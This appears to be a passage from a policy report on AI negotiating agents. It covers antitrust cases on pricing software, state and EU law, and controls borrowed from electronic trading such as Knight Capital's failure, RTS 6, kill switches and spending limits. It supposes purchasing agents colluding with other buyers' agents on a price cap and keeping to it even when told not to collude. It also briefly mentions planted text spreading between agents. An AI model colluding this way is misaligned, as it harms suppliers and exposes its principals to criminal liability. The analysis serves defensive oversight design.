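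The settlement removes the recent, detailed information that would let one landlord's rent respond to another's, but does not ban pricing software. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, which summarises an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that courts and regulators may treat training a model on competitors' data differently from using that data to recommend current prices.

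The case against the landlords continues. On 4 September 2026, the department proposed a settlement with the property manager Pinnacle that would stop it from using software that relies on other landlords' sensitive data. The department had already settled with RealPage and four other large landlords, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes. The software company is the hub, the competitors that use its software are the spokes, and an agreement among those competitors is the rim. A court can treat an arrangement with a rim as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. If there is no rim, the company has only separate contracts with its customers, and a court weighs the benefits of those contracts against their harm.

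Two US appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotel software from the same company, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, decided on 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case about Atlantic City casino hotels.

According to Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026), the Atlantic City guests claim that each hotel continuously uploaded its private prices and occupancy to Cendyn's software, which combined them with its competitors' figures. Martino, Weiss and colleagues at the law firm Baker McKenzie note that the hotels allegedly followed the software's recommendations about 90% of the time. The court also considered the claim that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying data. It decided only that the case could continue, so the guests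 still have to prove these claims.

The two rulings may conflict less than their results suggest. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* calls the later decision the first by an appeals court to directly address a hub-and-spoke claim about pricing software. Holland & Knight (2026) see a consensus forming that the central question is whether competitors gave the software confidential information that it pooled to recommend prices. If they did not, a claim that they agreed with one another is likely to fail. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) say in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the Supreme Court might still take up the issue.

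The question is useful when applied to negotiating agents. Ten suppliers do not pool anything just by choosing the same language model for their agents. But if one provider ran all ten agents and let each learn from the others' talks, every agent would know that the manufacturer had just paid a rival $97, and the arrangement would look a lot like the one in Atlantic City.

Glad raised the less obvious possibility that confidential prices could pass between competitors through a model, if its developer trains it on what customers type and the competitors know that. Contracts for business customers often rule out such training, so a company can reduce this risk by checking its own contract.

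### California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's main competition law to cover any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

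The definition does not require the data to be confidential, so it might include a common agent that reads competitors' public prices. Using such an agent would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion. Two agents that learn separately to charge $55 would probably fall outside the law's scope.

AB 325 may make more difference to the early stages of a lawsuit. Someone suing under California's competition law no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out that the companies acted independently. This helps a buyer who can see that ten suppliers charge the same price but can't yet examine their software. The buyer still has to make a plausible claim and prove it later.

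New York's law covers only rented homes but goes further. Since 15 December 2025, it has barred landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends terms. Newsday lists rents, lease renewals and ideal occupancy levels among those terms. New York was the first state with such a ban, according to Multifamily Dive.

RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025. According to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), the company argues that price recommendations are advice, which the US Constitution protects as speech, and that the law is too broad and its penalties too severe. In January 2026, the state's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the case. She argued in a February filing, summarised in MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026), that the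 law regulates anticompetitive conduct and does not affect protected speech.

The court does not appear to have ruled on either side's request. A ruling could matter well beyond housing. If a recommended rent is protected speech, an AI agent's advice to ask for $97 might also be protected, although the argument is weaker for an agent that makes the offer itself.

### Europe's broader test

EU law prohibits both agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Regulators therefore do not have to prove a formal agreement, and in some cases exchanging sensitive information is itself an infringement. Companies can still adapt to what they see their competitors doing, so independent learning from public prices is generally lawful in Europe as well.

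The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee who works under a company's direction. A company is responsible when an employee fixes prices, even if management did not know. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the law and do not bind the courts, but if courts accept the comparison, European companies will find it hard to deny responsibility for what their agents agree with competitors.

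The Commission has not yet decided a case about agents that learned to collude by themselves. In March 2026, a senior official said that a "large-scale exercise" on pricing algorithms was under way, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The Commission has also said it is working on at least one case. In the UK, the CMA opened an investigation in February 2026 into whether major hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. All of this concerns information that companies supply to an intermediary, and a market where each company's agent learns by itself would be a much harder case for European regulators too.

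### When buyers' agents agree on a maximum price

Purchasing agents could also collude. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents that none will pay suppliers more than a set amount.

Buyers' agents that agree to hold down a price can keep suppliers out of the market. Suppose ten manufacturers each want 1,000 components and value them at $100 apiece. Ten suppliers can each make 1,000, at a cost per component of $80 for the first supplier, $82 for the second, and so on up to $98. The price has to be at least $98 for every manufacturer to get all its components. If the buyers' agents agree to pay no more than $88, only five suppliers can afford to sell, and the manufacturers get only 5,000 of the 10,000 components they want.

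| | Price of $98 | Agreed maximum of $88 |
|---|---|---|
| Components sold | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Buyers' total gain | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Suppliers' total gain | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Combined gain | $110,000 | $80,000 |

The buyers triple their gain, but the suppliers lose $70,000. The agreement is as fragile as one between sellers, because each manufacturer gets only half the parts it wants. A manufacturer could secretly offer $91 to the supplier whose cost is $90.

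American law treats buyers' price-fixing much like sellers'. In 1948, the Supreme Court held that sugar refiners had broken the Sherman Act if they had agreed on what to pay for sugar beets, as farmers claimed. Companies can often buy together lawfully, as when small shops openly combine orders to get a discount. European guidelines distinguish this from a buyers' cartel, whose members coordinate in secret while each negotiates with the supplier as if it were acting alone. Agents that bargained separately while keeping to a shared limit of $88 would fit the description of a cartel.

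The companies that used the agents would face claims first. If a purchasing manager had asked for the arrangement, or had found out about it and done nothing, the case against the company would be strong. If nobody knew, an American court would have to decide whether an arrangement between two programs is an agreement between their owners. Contract law already holds companies to the purchases their agents make, but price-fixing can also be a crime, and a court may want more evidence of a human decision before it convicts anyone.

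In the United States, victims of price-fixing can sue for three times their losses, and each participant can be liable for the full sum. The suppliers in the example could therefore claim $210,000 from a single manufacturer that gained only a few thousand dollars from the scheme.

That manufacturer would probably turn to the company that supplied its agent, and PYMNTS expects a separate dispute over which of the two should have prevented the agreement. The usual liability limits in software contracts might protect the provider. But a provider that ran the agents for several manufacturers and let them share their price limits would be in a much weaker position, because it would be the hub of the arrangement. Glad lists engineers, data scientists and product managers among the individuals who could also face charges if their own conduct broke the law.

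A company can easily tell its agent not to collude, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' results suggest that it shouldn't depend on that instruction. Ordinary code can stop a purchasing agent from messaging competitors' agents, just as it can stop one from exceeding its mandate. But it can't prevent every form of coordination, because agents that see the same public prices can coordinate without exchanging messages.

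A company that finds "nobody goes above $88" in its agent's log has to decide quickly what to do, because the Justice Department offers protection from criminal conviction to the first company that reports a cartel and meets its other conditions. A competitor that finds the same message could report it first, and so could an employee. In January 2026, the department paid its first whistleblower reward in a competition case, $1 million for information about rigged bids in online car auctions.

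## Controls borrowed from electronic trading

Competition authorities usually act after buyers or suppliers have lost money. Financial regulators also require controls that stop a program while it is trading, because software places most orders on exchanges and a fault can cause huge losses within minutes. Two American failures, in May 2010 and August 2012, show what these controls must handle.

### The flash crash of May 2010

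On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the two federal market regulators, reconstructs what followed.

The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual orders with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

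High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the sales target of a program that was set to sell 9% of the volume traded. If 10,000 contracts were traded in a minute, its target was 900 sales. If traders passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 30,000, the target rose to 2,700, although no new buyer had appeared.

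The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told a Senate committee that the price rose by about 4% in the next three minutes.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had shut down because prices had moved beyond preset limits. The shutdowns protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers for some shares. Sell orders then matched placeholder bids as low as one cent, which dealers had entered only because exchange rules required them to quote a price at all times. By 2:47 p.m. the Dow Jones index was 9.16% below its previous close, according to the SEC. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion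 in market value. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

That evening, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. They chose the 60% threshold after the trades had taken place, and someone who had bought at 55% below the 2:40 p.m. price kept the shares.

The official report concludes that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three days before it. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.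 On any of these accounts, the fund's program worked as its owner had set it up, so a test of that program alone would probably have found no fault.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, had a more ordinary problem, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces to an old function called Power Peg. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

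In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept trading after customers' orders had been filled.

Knight turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

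Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It settled with the SEC for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule.

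### Testing before deployment

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow RTS 6, a technical standard the European Commission wrote to address the risks of trading technology. They must test a new algorithm away from the live market, check that it works with the exchange's systems, and introduce it with limits on what it can trade. Some firms test against data from past crises and then send a few small live orders, which staff examine closely.

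The component manufacturer could do much the same. It could test its agent against simulated suppliers during an imaginary shortage, then let it buy ten units at a time before trusting it with 1,000. RTS 6 requires firms to review any material change to an algorithm, but a language model's provider may change the model even when the manufacturer changes nothing. The earlier test results may then no longer be valid. The manufacturer's contract should require notice of a new version, and the agent should go back to small orders until it passes the tests again.

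### Limits that apply before each order

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them, as the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains. Under the text reproduced in the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's system must reject an order before it reaches the market if the order

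- would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit,
- exceeds sensible limits on price or size, or
- appears to be a duplicate.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer who runs a trading program can't raise the limit. It must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

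Knight had been subject to the rule for a year, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls were good enough. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

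Knight's position limits also ignored orders that had been sent but not yet filled. A limit on a purchasing agent's spending can have the same gap if the agent's offers are binding. If the agent has offered five suppliers $91 a unit for 1,000 components each, the manufacturer has no purchases on its books but could soon owe $455,000. Any running total of the agent's spending should therefore include open offers.

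The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. The manufacturer would similarly compare the agent's orders with the original request. If the factory asked for 1,000 units and the agent has already ordered 1,000, the software would block the next order. These limits are the easiest controls to borrow from exchanges because they need only the company's own figures.

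### Price bands and market-wide halts

Since 2013, US exchanges have kept each share within a moving price band. For a large company whose shares averaged $50 over the last five minutes, nobody can normally trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the market stays at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This prevents trades at one cent, but it may not stop a steady fall. A share that loses 4% every five minutes is down 22% after half an hour without reaching the edge of its band, because the band moves down with it.

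Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from a fixed point, the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it again. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In 2010, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, so the 9.16% drop did not trigger a halt. The S&P 500 was down by more than 8% at its lowest point that day, so the present rule would have stopped trading. Exchanges have used the 7% halt four times, all in March 2020.

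Badly designed trading halts can encourage selling. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a closure for the rest of the day at 7%. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors had reason to sell before the second one stopped trading. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the system.

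Pausing trading in one product can also disrupt trading in related products. On 24 August 2015, American price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares were not trading. Similarly, a manufacturer could be left with circuit boards but no connectors to fit them if a marketplace paused connector sales an hour after the manufacturer's agent bought the boards.

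### Kill switches and records

RTS 6 requires a trading firm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. EU exchanges must have a similar cancellation function in case a member loses control of its system.

A kill switch for a negotiating agent would have to stop its messages, withdraw its open offers and revoke its mandate. It could not undo an order that a supplier had already accepted. As with a cancelled mandate, the notice has to arrive before the supplier accepts, so the negotiation protocol needs a standard message that cancels every open offer from one principal. Whoever uses the switch should disconnect the agent before looking for the cause. Reverting to an earlier model first could make the problem worse, as happened when Knight's engineers removed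 their new code while the system was still trading.

Regulators use trading records to reconstruct events across many firms, which only works if the records are compatible. EU rules make high-frequency traders keep every order, including cancelled ones, in a set format for five years, with clocks accurate to 100 microseconds. Reports of completed trades also identify the algorithm responsible. Negotiating agents don't need such precise clocks. A common log format with fields for the agent and its model version would help much more, since an investigator comparing ten suppliers' logs would otherwise first have to learn ten formats.

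### What European supervisors found

RTS 6 requires every firm to assess itself each year against the whole standard. The assessment includes a test of whether the firm's systems could handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. The firm's risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it.

The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers the self-assessments of ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks before each order, and the assessments were better than in the regulator's 2018 review. But some firms had skipped parts of the standard, such as the part on outsourced technology. Some ran unsophisticated simulations, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the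 people who built them.

The FCA's findings on bought-in software are the most relevant to negotiating agents. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed them. Most companies that use a negotiating agent will be in the same position, with far fewer technical staff than a trading firm.

In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance for national supervisors in February 2026. ESMA (2026) says the supervisors' practices had diverged on checks before each order, governance, testing and outsourcing. The guidance also covers the use of AI in trading. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a 2024 joint review and holds firms responsible for algorithms they outsource. The guidance is not binding, and firms do not have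 to explain departures from it, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* notes that the 2024 review followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but about $1.4 billion was sold before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader had dismissed a window that listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million. A hard limit on the order's total size would have helped more than another warning.

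ESMA also defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading is algorithmic if a program sets any detail of an order, such as its price, even when a person intervenes. A similar definition for negotiating agents would stop companies from escaping the rules by having a manager click "approve".

### Where the analogy breaks down

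One share in a company is the same as any other, so an order can be described in a few fields that software checks instantly. The component contract also covers delivery, warranties and renewal, and a check on price and size would miss a clause that renews it for five years. Before committing, the agents could fill in a short form for the software to check, listing the price, quantity, delivery date, length of contract and the most each side could owe. The contract would have to say that the form prevails over the messages, because otherwise an agent could agree to one thing in conversation and enter another on the form.

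Exchange members accept one rulebook, which sets in advance when trading stops and who can cancel a trade. Two companies whose agents interact over A2A have no shared rules except those in any contract between them.

Brokers also have a financial reason to police their customers, because a broker may have to pay if a customer can't. The company that provides a purchasing agent usually has no such liability. Brokers need a licence, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance refers to a requirement that the designers of their trading algorithms register, but there is no such registration for the designers of purchasing agents.

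Price bands require recent prices for the same product. A marketplace that sells thousands of identical components a day has those prices, but a supplier quoting for a custom part may be the only source of a price. The manufacturer could compare the quote with its own past orders, which would catch a quote of $910 but would not help much in judging a quote of $97.

| Control | What it needs | Would it work for the component order? |
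|---|---|---|
| Testing | Notice of model changes | Yes, but the results go out of date |
| Limits on spending, size and duplicates | The company's own figures | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Price band | Recent prices for the same goods | For a standard part, but not a custom one |
| Market-wide halt | A common measure and someone in charge | Only inside a marketplace |
| Kill switch | A way to withdraw open offers | Yes, except for accepted orders |
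| Records for supervisors | A common format and a supervisor | Partly, by contract |

Negotiating agents are easier to control than trading programs in one respect. A trader can lose money if an order waits half a second, but a factory ordering parts for next month can usually wait an hour. A marketplace of agents can therefore pause negotiations long enough for people to read what happened.

### A spending limit and a pause

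Suppose the manufacturer's agents normally commit up to $20,000 an hour. The manufacturer could limit them to $50,000 in any 60 minutes and require approval for larger single orders. If a fault made an agent place a $1,000 order every second, the limit would stop it after 50 seconds. Without the limit, the agent would commit $2.7 million in 45 minutes, the time Knight took to stop its faulty orders.

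Like an approval threshold, the limit has to cover all the company's agents together. It also should not reset automatically, because a fault that began on Friday evening could then use up another $50,000 every hour until Monday. Once the agents reach the limit, they should stay stopped until a person has looked at the orders.

This control is useless against an agent that pays $97 instead of $91 all year, since it never spends unusually fast.

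A pause would apply to the whole marketplace. For a standard component, the marketplace could take the median price of the last 50 sales, say $90, and allow agents to make binding deals between $72 and $108. A deal outside that range would not bind until both principals had confirmed it. If more than 5% of the deals in an hour fell outside their ranges, the marketplace would stop all new commitments for 30 minutes. Agents could keep talking during the pause, and the marketplace would suspend the deadlines on their offers so that none expired before trading resumed.

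The flash crash suggests some refinements. The number of deals is a poor sign of health, since agents could be reselling the same 200 components to one another, so the marketplace should also track how many units reach buyers who will use them. The median also needs protection, because a supplier with two accounts could sell to itself at $120 until the permitted range moved up. And if ten suppliers all charge $97, whether or not competition law forbids it, the median becomes $97 and their prices stay within the permitted range.

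These thresholds are only illustrations. Nobody has tested a pause in a large market of negotiating agents, and the Chinese experience is a reason to try the numbers in simulation first.

### Who could order a pause

Most trading pauses on a stock exchange happen automatically under published rules, but the SEC can also suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days. No regulator has a comparable general power over purchases of components.

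A marketplace operator's terms of use could give it the power to pause negotiations. But an operator that earns a fee on each deal loses money during a pause, so it may hesitate to order one. A pause also helps one side if the price of copper is moving, so the operator could face accusations of favouritism whenever it used its own judgement. Automatic triggers, published beforehand, would reduce both problems. An outside reviewer could later check whether the operator had followed them.

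A company that provides agents to millions of people could stop all of them at once, as Meta presumably could with Muse. That would help if planted text were spreading from agent to agent, but it would also remove many buyers from the market at the same time, much as happened when the trading firms withdrew in 2010. The provider might do better to block new commitments and leave existing offers open for their owners to confirm.

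When two companies' agents negotiate directly, with no marketplace between them, each company can stop only its own agent. Card networks and banks could refuse the payment, but a supplier that gives credit might already have made the parts by the time payment is due.
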